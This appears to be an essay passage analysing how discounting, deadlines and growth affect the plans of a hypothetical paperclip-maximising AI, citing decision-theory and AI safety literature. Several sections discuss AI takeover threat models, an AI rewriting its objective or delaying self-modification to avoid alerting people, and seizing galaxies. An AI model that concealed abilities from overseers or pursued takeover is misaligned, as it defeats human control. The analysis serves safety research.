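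Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that if a score can depend on the whole history, any behaviour maximises some score, such as one that gives the highest value to whatever history the behaviour produces. So an AI can maximise something without having goals in the ordinary sense. Ngo broadly agrees, and adds that no theorem requires an agent's preferences to be about states. He thinks people's preferences are often about histories. For example, someone who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Even the traveller who cares only about states never returns to exactly the same one, since they are slightly older and remember the trip. An observer who calls the trip wasteful has to decide that those differences don't matter.

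John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) shows that the coherence argument does rule out some behaviour when what counts as a state is fixed in advance and only the final state matters. Suppose an AI can set the number of paperclips in a warehouse to anything from 0 to 100 at each step, and always leaves it unchanged. It keeps 3 paperclips when it could have 100, and keeps 100 when it could have 3. This behaviour can be optimal only if every final number is equally good. The result no longer holds if the AI can also earn rewards along the way, because it might earn one for leaving the number unchanged.

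Adding a complete log to the state has the same effect, because "three paperclips, never changed" and "three paperclips, reduced from 100" become different states. Two different histories can never lead to the same state, so the AI never faces the same pair of options twice and its choices cannot conflict. The theorem then rules out nothing, and Shah's point applies to end-state objectives too.

A commenter on the theorem asked why anyone should expect a superintelligent AI to have the restricted kind of preferences that the theorem assumes. Wentworth answered that an AI that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising a score for things far away from it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goals, which is a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. *There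 are no coherence theorems* is more sceptical than Shah, and denies that any theorem states that agents who don't maximise expected scores risk choosing strategies worse than an available alternative.

Wentworth's answer is plausible, but he starts from an AI that makes long-term plans, so he can't show that every capable AI will make them. How far ahead an AI's preferences reach also matters. Byrnes suggests that if an AI acted on preferences about the world in ten years, even someone who didn't know its goal would recognise that it was pursuing one. An AI that only ever acted on preferences about the next five seconds would seem much less goal-directed, especially if those preferences kept changing.

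## What a 2 percent annual discount does

With a discount of 2 percent a year, a paperclip made 35 years from now counts half as much as one made today. A paperclip made in a century counts 14 percent as much, and one made in 1,000 years counts about 2.5 billionths as much.

The horizon is in principle endless, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which all the remaining weight adds up to no more than some small share of the total. With a 2 percent discount and a share of 1 percent, the effective horizon is 233 years. This definition assumes that the reward for any one step has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, years beyond the effective horizon can still matter a great deal to the AI. If the factory could make a trillion times as many paperclips in year 1,000 as it does now, that year's output would count about 2,500 times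 as much as this year's. The effect of a discount therefore depends on how fast the factory can grow.

### A yearly chance that everything ends

A 2 percent annual discount has the same effect on a paperclip maximiser's choices as a 1.96 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that destroys both the AI and its factory, stopping all production. Suppose an AI doesn't discount but faces this risk. The factory has an even chance of lasting 35 years, so paperclips planned for year 35 count half as much in the AI's average score as paperclips made now, and the AI ranks all plans just as a discounting AI does. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a fixed chance of dying at each step as a philosophical justification for discounting.

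An AI that faces a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe behaves differently from one that discounts by 2 percent a year if it can reduce that risk. Suppose it makes one paperclip a year, so that it will make 50 on average before the catastrophe. Halving the risk would raise the average to 100, so the AI has a strong reason to spend resources on prevention. An AI that discounts by 2 percent in a perfectly safe world has nothing to prevent, because the discount is part of its objective.

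The chance of lasting a long time also depends on how certain the yearly risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. The chance of lasting 100 years is then 21 percent, compared with 13 percent for a known risk of 2 percent. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 46,000, which is 13,000 times higher than with the known risk. Nearly all of that chance comes from the case where the risk is 1 percent. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman for the result that the lowest plausible rate determines the average discount over long periods. The commenter uses this to argue that if humanity has an even chance of reaching a stable and safe condition, its expected future is very long, whatever the risk is today.

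### The growth-against-discount rule

Suppose an AI can collect a reward once, at a time of its choice, and the reward grows while it waits. Let $R(t)$ be the size of the reward at time $t$ and $\rho$ (rho) the discount rate. The discounted value is

$$V(t) = R(t)\,e^{-\rho t}$$

and its growth rate is

$$\frac{V'(t)}{V(t)} = \frac{R'(t)}{R(t)} - \rho$$

The first term on the right is the growth rate of the reward. Waiting raises the value while this rate is above the discount rate and lowers it once the rate falls below, so the AI should collect the reward when the two are equal. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show in *Why wait?* that this rule underlies problems that economists, psychologists, biologists and AI researchers had treated separately, such as when to retire or when an animal should stop growing and start to reproduce.

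In the factory model without a deadline, a machine that makes one paperclip a year for ever is worth 50 paperclips today, because the weights of all future years add up to 50. (From here on the discount compounds continuously, like the factory's growth, which changes the figures only slightly.) If the factory builds machines until year $s$ and then makes paperclips for ever, its score is

$$V(s) = 50\,e^{(g-0.02)s}$$

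| Switching time | Score at 10 percent growth | Score at 2 percent growth | Score at 1 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Year 50 | 2,730 | 50 | 30 |
| Year 100 | 149,000 | 50 | 18 |
| Year 200 | 444 million | 50 | 7 |

At 1 percent growth, the AI makes paperclips from the first day and never builds a second machine. At 10 percent, each year of delay raises the score by about 8 percent, so an AI that keeps comparing "start now" with "start next year" never makes any paperclips. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that constant rates always give one of these extremes, because an agent that begins by waiting will wait for ever.

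At 10 percent growth, the AI could beat every plan in the table by putting half its machines on paperclips from the start. Output would then grow by 5 percent a year while the weights fell by only 2 percent, so the discounted total would be infinite.

A limit on space solves the problem. If machines wear out at 5 percent a year and the site has room for ten, an AI with a 2 percent discount rate spends 46 years filling the site and then makes five paperclips a year for ever. Unlike an AI with a deadline, it never stops replacing machines. It also has no reason to melt a machine into four paperclips, because the machine's future output is worth about 14 paperclips today, even if the machine is never replaced. If the discount rate were above 5 percent, the AI would never build a second machine.

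Adding a 2 percent discount to the original 50-year deadline changes very little. A paperclip made $x$ years before the end now has $e^{0.02x}$ times the weight of one made on the last day, so the AI begins production slightly sooner, when the time left is

$$x = \frac{1}{0.02}\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1-0.02} = 11.2 \text{ years}$$

instead of 10. It makes 543 paperclips instead of 546. This is the formula for the insect colonies with the discount rate in place of the workers' death rate, which makes sense, since both reduce what a new machine or worker can be expected to contribute later. A discount has a large effect only if it is close to the growth rate. At 8 percent, production would start 20 years before the deadline, and at 10 percent or more the AI would make paperclips from the first day.

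### Growth that slows down

Nothing physical can grow by 10 percent a year for ever. An AI that spreads through space at a constant speed reaches a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time. If matter is spread evenly, the resources within reach grow with the cube of time:

$$R(t) \propto t^3, \qquad \frac{R'(t)}{R(t)} = \frac{3}{t}$$

The growth rate is 10 percent in year 30, 2 percent in year 150 and 0.3 percent in year 1,000. If the AI can collect only once, by turning everything it has reached into paperclips, the best time is after $3/0.02 = 150$ years. Collecting in year 100 would lower its score by 19 percent, and collecting in year 200 by 13 percent. Waiting until year 1,000 would give it about 300 times the resources it had in year 150, but a score about 80,000 times lower.

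The waiting time is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so a 4 percent discount would halve it to 75 years. Slower growth in the reward also shortens it. In Tannira and Bettencourt's own example, the reward grows by the same amount each year, and the best waiting time is $1/\rho$, or 50 years at 2 percent.

*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a forum essay, contains a similar calculation for a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light from the centre of the Milky Way. The galaxy is roughly a flat disc, so the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the square of time. Value halves every ten years, a rate the author took from returns on investment. By the essay's formula, the first ten years make up 3.3 percent of the total value and all later years 96.7 percent, but the author reversed the two figures. The broader conclusion that the distant future counts for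 little still holds, because 99 percent of the total comes from the first 121 years, when the civilisation has covered only a tiny part of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. If its members lived 100 times faster than people do and discounted by their own sense of time, 99 percent would come from the first 15 months.

The author acknowledged that some form of endless exponential growth would change the result, such as a loophole in physics or knowledge that kept raising the value of each star. Without such growth, any steady percentage discount eventually outweighs expansion through space, though this can take a long time. With a 2 percent discount, the AI that collects once would expand for 150 years before it made any paperclips.

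### How diminishing returns spread production over time

The factory makes no paperclips for years and then switches completely to making them because every paperclip counts the same, however many the factory makes that year. If the thousandth paperclip of the year adds less to the score than the first, the AI scores higher by making some every year.

Let $\eta$ (eta) measure how fast the returns diminish: when yearly output rises by 1 percent, the value of one more paperclip falls by $\eta$ percent. Tannira and Bettencourt consider what happens if the AI holds back one unit of output now and invests it. The investment grows at the rate $g$, but the extra output comes later, which costs $\rho$, and in a year when output is higher and each unit is worth less. In the best plan these effects balance at all times, so moving a little output from one year to another gains nothing. That gives

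$$\text{growth rate of output} = \frac{g-\rho}{\eta}$$

Economists call this the Keynes–Ramsey rule. If the score for each year is the logarithm of that year's output, $\eta$ is 1, and output should grow by 8 percent a year. The factory grows by 10 percent a year when all its machines build more machines, so 8 percent growth takes 80 percent of them, and the other 20 percent make paperclips from the first day. If returns diminish twice as fast, with $\eta = 2$, output should grow by 4 percent a year, so 60 percent of the machines make paperclips.

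If returns diminish only mildly, the AI would still put off production. For example, if the yearly score is the square root of output, $\eta$ is 0.5 and the rule gives 16 percent growth, which the factory can't reach even with every machine used for building. So a designer who wants paperclips soon would have to combine a discount with steeply diminishing returns, or use a discount larger than any growth rate the AI could achieve.

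### Time consistency

An AI that plans to make paperclips later also has to stick to its plan. Its objective is *time-consistent* if the mere passage of time never gives the AI a reason to change its plan. A fixed percentage discount is time-consistent because the relative value of two paperclips doesn't depend on when the AI compares them. At 2 percent a year, a paperclip made in year 31 counts 1/1.02 times as much as one made in year 30, whether the AI compares them in year 0 or in year 30.

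*Hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later, does not have this property. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of an agent that weights money $t$ days away by $1/(1+t)$. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most things people can.) On Monday, the agent compares 16 on Tuesday with 30 on Wednesday. They are worth 8 and 10 to it, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is available at once and worth 16, while the 30 is a day away and worth 15, so the agent takes the 16. Lattimore and Hutter mention a similar reversal in people, many of whom prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow.

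The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if a result's weight depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. After 30 days, a choice between a result on day 30 and one on day 31 becomes a choice between today and tomorrow. The preference stays the same in every such case only if each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same fraction, which is what exponential discounting does.

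Lattimore and Hutter generalised the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its later weights are its original weights multiplied by a constant. A fixed deadline meets this condition. An AI that doesn't discount but faces a constant yearly risk of not surviving, whose size it doesn't know, also meets it, although its weights may look hyperbolic. Tannira and Bettencourt show that for one distribution of possible risks with a mean of 2 percent, a result $t$ years away has weight $1/(1+0.02t)$. But each year the AI survives makes the higher risks less likely, and updating its estimate in this way keeps its later weights proportional to the original ones.

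A horizon that moves forward each day fails the test. Suppose the factory's AI always counts the paperclips made in the next 50 years. It plans to build machines for 40 years and then make paperclips for ten. A year later, its horizon has also moved forward a year, so production is still 40 years away, and the AI never makes any paperclips. If it counted only the next five years, it would make paperclips from the first day and never expand the factory, because building machines increases the total only when more than ten years remain.

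Lattimore and Hutter give an even simpler example. An agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, always below 1. An agent that looks only at the current step and the next one always prefers to wait, so it never collects. An agent that discounts by 2 percent per step would collect 7/8 on the seventh step. Many game-playing programs have a moving horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter say this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

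Simulations have produced the same behaviour. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulated agents that could take a small reward at once or work towards a larger one. Agents that discounted exponentially behaved consistently at every rate tested. Agents that discounted hyperbolically did too, except at one setting, where the agent took the small reward at every step while planning to start working towards the larger one at the next step. Consistency can also help in training. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a learning method that accounted for changes in its own later behaviour reached high scores faster than one that did not.

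An AI that foresees its own change of mind has a reason, under its present objective, to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it would treat its future self somewhat like another agent with different goals, and might rewrite its objective. It could replace the weight $1/(1+t)$ with $1/(1+t+m)$, where $m$ is the time since the rewrite. In their example, if the agent makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday $m$ is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, and the agent waits as planned. The factory's AI with a moving 50-year horizon could likewise fix the end of the horizon at year 50, and would then make 546 paperclips in that time instead of none.

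If the AI doesn't rewrite itself, for instance because its designers have made that impossible, it could try to bind its future self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy mention making that self less intelligent or withholding information from it. An AI that can change its goals might also delay doing so to avoid alerting people to that ability. Miller and Yampolskiy therefore urge programmers who can choose an AI's objective to make it time-consistent. This removes this particular reason for self-modification but doesn't guarantee that the objective is good.

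### The proposal for a very short half-life

A contributor to an AI safety forum proposed making powerful AI safe to test by giving it an extremely steep discount. A paperclip maximiser might be able to start a plan to take over the world with a ten-minute phone call. But if the plan takes half a year and the AI gives almost no weight to anything that far off, it would spend the ten minutes making paperclips instead. The designers could gradually lengthen the discount's half-life as they grew more confident in the AI.

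To estimate how short the half-life would have to be, the proposer first estimated how much the AI could gain by taking over the world. The earth has a mass of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ grams. Allowing a few hundred times more for the benefit of working undisturbed, a takeover might multiply the AI's output by $10^{30}$, or about $2^{100}$. The discount cancels that gain after 100 half-lives, so the AI should not attempt a takeover if its fastest plan takes longer than that. The limit is 100 seconds with a half-life of one second, but 3,500 years with a 2 percent annual discount.

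The estimate does not depend much on the size of the prize, since making the prize a thousand times larger adds only ten half-lives. It depends more on the assumption that the AI has to give up paperclips now to gain power. One commenter objected that if the AI gives up nothing by starting a long plan, it will start one anyway, because even a minute gain is better than none. For example, an AI might be able to make the phone call while it waits for a delivery of wire, without losing any paperclips.

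The same commenter pointed out that power and paperclips may grow together. Suppose each machine could build new machines and make paperclips without doing less of either. The factory would then grow by 10 percent a year under any discount, even if the AI cared only about the next few minutes. A series of plans to make as many paperclips as possible within minutes could add up to a takeover that the AI never planned. The commenter thought the proposal would be safer if power could be used for only one purpose at a time and, following the growth-against-discount rule, grew more slowly than the discount. With a half-life of one second, power would have to double more than once a second for the AI to put off making paperclips. No factory can do that, though software that copies itself onto other computers might come closer.

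A steep discount also makes the AI indifferent to later harm. With a half-life of one second, damage a minute from now counts about a billionth of a billionth as much as damage now. Another commenter expected the AI to remove its discount because the discount got in the way of its goals. The proposer replied that the discount is part of the goal, so an AI that cares about results now gains nothing now by becoming more patient. That reply holds for an exponential discount but not for a hyperbolic one.

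*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes something similar for an AI that only answers questions, but with a cut-off instead of a half-life. If a plan to deceive people would benefit the AI only after the cut-off, the AI has no reason to carry it out, and might reveal it if doing so raised its score before then.

### Yudkowsky's objections and the replies

In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that results should not count for less just because they come later. He accepts discounting for other reasons, such as inflation, the return on alternative investments or the chance of a catastrophe. He rejects the idea that clean water for a poor family is literally 5 percent more important in 2008 than clean water for a similar family in 2009, and compares it to racial discrimination.

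Yudkowsky also objects to the results of compounding. At 5 percent a year, saving one person from torture today is worth as much as saving 168 people from it a century later. At 2 percent, the figure is about seven, but it passes a googol ($10^{100}$) after some 11,600 years. A 5 percent discount implies that it would be worth burning more than 1.2 billion people today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600. At 2 percent, the number is about 3,200. He objects too to cutting off an AI's planning horizon after a thousand years, and warns that any discount that isn't exponential would put a person in conflict with their future self.

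*For Discount Rates*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that the best way to help people in the far future is usually to invest and let them spend the proceeds as they wish. At a 2 percent return, an investment grows by a factor of a googol in about 12,000 years, so even someone who cared only slightly about the distant future should want to invest for it. Because hardly anyone does, *For Discount Rates* concludes that hardly anyone cares about the distant future. A project to protect future people from disasters should therefore be compared with investing the same money for them, which means discounting at the market rate of return.

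That is a good argument about how to spend money, but not a reason to put a discount in an AI's objective. Yudkowsky had already accepted discounting for alternative investments. In the factory model, the return on investment is the growth of the machines, which the AI already counts when it compares plans. Adding a discount to the objective to represent that return would count it twice. With 10 percent growth and a 10 percent discount, an AI without a deadline would be indifferent between building machines for a century and starting production today.

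Economists mostly don't share Yudkowsky's main objection. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, write that both traditional and behavioural economists treat an inconsistent discount rate, not a rate above zero, as the sign of irrationality. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that even inconsistent preferences are rational by economists' usual definition, since an agent can disagree with its future self just as two people can disagree. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that a person and their future self could bargain instead of fighting.

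Yudkowsky wrote the essay after the researcher Carl Shulman gave him a new argument involving time travel. If a paperclip made a year from now counts for less than one made today, then one made a year ago should count for more. At 2 percent a year, a paperclip made 1,000 years ago counts about 400 million times as much as one made today, and the multiple keeps growing the further back the AI goes. Even a tiny chance of reaching the distant past would be worth more than anything the AI could do in the present. Shulman used a 5 percent discount and concluded that such an AI would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend everything it had on trying to travel back in time.

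The discounted sum in the factory model starts today, so paperclips made before then add nothing to the score. This removes the nearly infinite incentive to go back and make them, but the AI could still gain by returning to the start date later. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* considers an AI that has a 10 percent annual discount and puts the chance of time travel at 0.1 percent. After about 70 years, the weight of new results has also fallen to roughly 0.1 percent. From then on, the AI does best to look for a way back to the start and do its work there. With a 2 percent discount, this would happen after about 350 years. The plan is time-consistent, so the AI would want its future self to follow it.

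The proposed remedy is to keep changing the AI's objective so that the past never counts for much, and to compensate the AI for each change so that it has no reason to resist. The essay admits this is imperfect, because the AI might create other agents to research time travel and bring resources back to the present.

Some commenters thought that 0.1 percent was far too high, perhaps by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The author answered that an exponential discount factor eventually falls below any fixed probability. At 2 percent, a chance 100 orders of magnitude smaller would delay the search by about 11,600 years. A better objection is that a large reward for success doesn't make an hour of research valuable if the hour barely changes the chance of success.

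The incentive doesn't depend entirely on discounting. An AI that doesn't discount but can make its resources grow by 10 percent a year would also like to take them back a thousand years and let them grow from there. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI with no discount would have an infinite incentive to spend everything on escaping the universe before it runs down. Both AIs would be pursuing a tiny chance of an enormous reward, which is a problem for any AI that maximises an average score with no upper limit.

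## Objectives with no end date and no discount

In the factory model, each year added to the deadline postpones the start of production by a year.

| Deadline | Production starts | Total paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Year 50 | Year 40 | 546 |
| Year 100 | Year 90 | 81,000 |
| Year 500 | Year 490 | about $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Year 1,000 | Year 990 | about $10^{44}$ |

In any given year, an AI with a late enough deadline would still be building machines. But if an AI with no deadline followed this pattern and built machines for ever, it would never make a paperclip, which is the worst possible result.

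No other plan is best either. In the time a machine takes to make one paperclip, it could build a tenth of another machine. That tenth makes up for the missing paperclip within about ten years and adds to the total forever after. So the AI can improve on any plan that includes making paperclips by making slightly fewer at some point and building slightly more machinery. An AI that committed itself to starting paperclip production in year 1,000 would do far better than one that kept waiting, but nothing in its objective favours year 1,000 over year 1,001.

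The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar puzzle in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces. He asked when someone should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which "continues to get better forever". A mortal owner should drink it before dying. For an immortal owner, the wine will always be better tomorrow, so no day is the best day, but never opening the bottle is worse than drinking it on any day. If the wine's quality approached a limit of 100 points, the immortal owner could wait until it reached 99 and lose very little. If the quality rises without limit, the wine would have been twice as good on some later day, whichever day the owner picks.

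The owner has only two options each day, to drink or to wait. *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes puzzles of this kind, in which an agent has finitely many options at any one time but infinitely many future occasions to choose.

### The procrastination paradox

An AI might also put a task off for ever when it gains nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in a 2013 note, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their AI wants to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

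1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or leave it alone.
3. I will leave it alone only if I have found an argument that I will still press it later.
4. I trust my own arguments, so in both cases I will press the button eventually.
5. Doing nothing now is therefore just as good as pressing it.

The AI reaches the same conclusion at every step and never presses the button. Unlike the owner of the wine, it had a good plan available, which was to press the button at once. The mistake is in the fourth step, because each argument relies on a later one and the chain has no end. A known final step would solve the problem, because the AI could not rely on a later self there and would press the button.

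The paradox grew out of work on AIs that rewrite their own programs. Fallenstein and Soares consider an AI with a safe default action, which it abandons only if it can prove that some alternative is at least as good. Suppose it wants to replace itself with a successor that works the same way. To show that this is safe, it has to assume that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same mathematical axioms, that assumption implies that the axioms are consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. An AI that adopts the assumption anyway has inconsistent axioms, from which it can prove anything, including that a terrible plan is a good one.

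With the standard axioms of set theory, the AI cannot justify trusting its successors, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. For the same reason, it can't approve even obviously safe changes to its own program. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb. It is difficult to let the AI trust its successors without also letting it procrastinate.

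One partial solution gives each successor slightly weaker axioms, but an AI that starts at level seven can then rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares find more promise in an endless series of systems, each of which can trust the next about a limited class of claims. These include claims that something holds at every future date, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world. They exclude "I will press the button eventually", because no finite wait could prove it false. They can include a comparison of two discounted totals, because the weight of everything after a given date is known and shrinks towards zero. A discount can therefore help an AI trust its successors, as well as limiting how much it gains by waiting.

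According to *Vingean Reflection*, another scheme, Marcello's Waterfall, falls into the paradox because the AI trusts its future self to achieve the goal, but Parametric Polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall avoid it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two that do not.

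Fallenstein and Soares accept that a real AI would not reason about the physical world by formal proof. They still expect similar problems without formal proof, because the argument about the button requires only that the AI trust its later reasoning enough. A scheme that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same flaw.

### Ranking infinite totals

Even an AI that never considers waiting has trouble with an unbounded objective, because every factory that makes paperclips for ever has the same infinite total, and a fire that destroys the first billion doesn't change it. Uncertainty makes this worse, because a plan with a 1 percent chance of producing paperclips for ever has the same infinite average score as a plan with a 99 percent chance. An AI would have this problem if it saw even a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless supply of wire.

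Economists who study growth sometimes use the *overtaking criterion*, which ranks one plan above another if the first plan's running total is higher from some date onwards. Making a million paperclips a year is then better than making one a year. If two factories are identical except that one makes an extra paperclip on the first day, that factory is better, because its total is always one paperclip higher.

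Some pairs of plans still cannot be ranked. Suppose factory A makes one paperclip in year 0 and two in every even year after that, while factory B makes two in every odd year. The factory with the higher total changes every year, so neither stays ahead permanently.

In the original factory, the criterion can rank different starting dates, but it always ranks a later one higher. If the AI starts production in year 50 instead of year 40, the factory makes 148 paperclips a year instead of 55, and its running total is ahead from year 56 onwards. Starting in year 60 is better than starting in year 50 for the same reason, and so on without end.

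The criterion works much better if growth has a limit. In the factory with room for only ten machines, an AI with a 2 percent discount fills the site in 46 years and then makes five paperclips a year. No other plan gets permanently ahead of this one, so removing the discount changes nothing there.

Another possible fix is to score a plan by its average yearly output over the whole future. For the ten-machine factory, the highest possible average is five paperclips a year. But as Hutter points out, changing a finite number of terms doesn't affect an infinite average. The AI could maintain a single machine and make nothing for a million years, then fill the site with machines and still average five paperclips a year, so waiting one more day to start would never lower its score.

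Adding up how far each plan falls short of the average would break the tie. Compared with making five paperclips a year from the first day, filling the site at once makes 230 fewer paperclips, and waiting a century before filling it makes 730 fewer. Hutter objects that in more complicated environments this sum may keep swinging back and forth, which is much the same problem as before.

A designer could also put a ceiling on the score. Suppose $N$ paperclips score $N/(N+1{,}000{,}000)$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The AI would then prefer a 99 percent chance of endless production to a 1 percent chance. But it would still be indifferent between making one paperclip a year for ever and making a million a year for ever, because both score 1. A ceiling also doesn't always prevent postponement. An immortal owner has no best day to drink the wine whose quality approaches 100 points, even though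 that quality has a ceiling.

An AI with a target it can reach has no need to keep expanding. If only the first million paperclips count, every plan that is certain to make a million gets the full score. But like the AI with the button, it has no reason to hurry either. A small yearly risk of breakdown would give it a reason to start early.

### An immortal agent that never collects its reward

Hutter faced these problems when choosing a horizon for his ideal agent, AIXI. A fixed lifetime or a steady discount imposes an arbitrary time scale, so he considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the agent always looks ahead by some multiple of the time it has already lived. He thinks people do something similar, since a person aged $k$ usually doesn't plan for much more than the next $k$ years. He favours the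 weights $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the number $k$. These weights make the agent's horizon grow faster than any computable function.

Totals with these weights are finite because Hutter's rewards have a ceiling, but the original factory's output has none. With weights of $1/k^2$, the discount is about 2 percent a year in year 100 and 0.2 percent in year 1,000. It soon falls far below the factory's 10 percent growth, so the AI again has no best time to start production.

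Hutter also tried an infinite horizon. To avoid infinite totals, he considered which action would be best now under longer and longer finite horizons, and had the agent take one that is best for infinitely many of those horizons. At least one such action always exists if the agent has a finite number of possible actions. In the factory example, an AI following this rule builds machines forever, because in any given year, building is best for every deadline more than ten years away.

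Hutter gives the example of an agent that has to work to earn holidays. After $k$ days of work in a row, it can take $k^2$ days off, and only days off bring a reward. If it has 110 days to live, it should work for ten and then rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of rest. If it has 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer it has to live, the later its holiday starts, so with an infinite horizon it works for ever and earns no reward, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior".

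He suspected that an infinite horizon would work properly in environments where consequences are less spread out over time, but had not proved it. The factory example suggests that the exceptions include some ordinary activities, because any investment that keeps compounding can produce the same behaviour.

### Collecting matter before it moves out of reach

A real factory would eventually run out of matter to build with. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how quickly a civilisation could send self-copying machines to every galaxy within its reach. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining equipment, and the mined material becomes solar collectors in orbit around the sun, which power more mining. Although each batch takes five years to process and put into position, the mining uses up the whole planet in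 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The collectors then power devices that launch probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket to slow itself down on arrival.

| Launch speed (share of the speed of light) | Type of rocket | Galaxies within reach | Time needed to power the launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 percent | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
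| 99 percent | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times apply if the collectors surround the sun and the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams. If that part weighed 500 tonnes, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of dust between galaxies and of rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. With ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

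An AI that cares about the ultimate total of paperclips has a reason to launch its probes early. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so some galaxies that a probe launched today could reach will be out of reach for one launched later. Delay therefore permanently reduces the matter the AI can collect. Once it controls a tonne of iron, though, it can usually wait to use it, because the iron will make just as many paperclips in a billion years.

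Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar distinction between taking resources and using them. A civilisation with no use for distant galaxies might still occupy them to stop rivals or breakaway groups from getting there first. Its probes could then wait there unobtrusively.

### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI that wants to do as much computing as possible might gain by waiting. Under *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a physical constant. Computers can avoid many erasures, but they still have to correct errors, which involves erasing bits. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and is getting colder, so this minimum will fall. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated that the same energy could eventually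 power $10^{30}$ times as much computing. On that estimate, the earth's mass could power more computing in the far future than the whole observable universe could today.

They offered this as a possible reason why humans have seen no aliens. Advanced civilisations might be *aestivating*, which means sleeping through the hot season.

Such a civilisation would expand first, because typical clusters of galaxies will be isolated from one another in about 120 billion years, long before the universe reaches its lowest temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could bring home about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but gathering it would use up more than 90 percent of all the mass within reach. The amount brought home would be about 100 times smaller if thin gas and dark matter proved useless as fuel.

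After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature stops falling, so there is nothing more to gain by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues say this avoids the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In Pollock's terms, the wine eventually stops improving. Practical limits on building computer memory might make it sensible to start sooner, in about 270 billion years.

Only an extraordinarily patient AI would wait that long. A gain of $10^{30}$ over 1.4 trillion years averages about five billionths of 1 percent a year. Under the growth-against-discount rule, an AI with a discount rate much above that should use its energy straight away. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could pause its minds and experience the wait as an instant, but this helps only if the civilisation discounts by experienced time rather than calendar time.

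Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics is wrong. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or *entropy*, out of the computer and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that it must go into the radiation that fills space. But the universe today is full of hot and cold objects, and an engine running between a hot one and a cold one can power erasures until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits the engine can erase does not depend on how cold space is, so a civilisation loses nothing by erasing them now. Waiting helps only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such temperature difference.

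Even matter with no useful energy left would be worth taking. Bennett and colleagues describe using it to build insulated containers that trap some of the radiation from space, which then serves as one more cold object. They conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation another reason to seize as much of it as possible. They are unsure whether waiting would still have any advantage in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

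The criticism seems right, and it removes most of the case for staying dormant for a long time before using anything. It doesn't weaken the case for rapid expansion, which both papers accept.

### Paperclips in a finite universe

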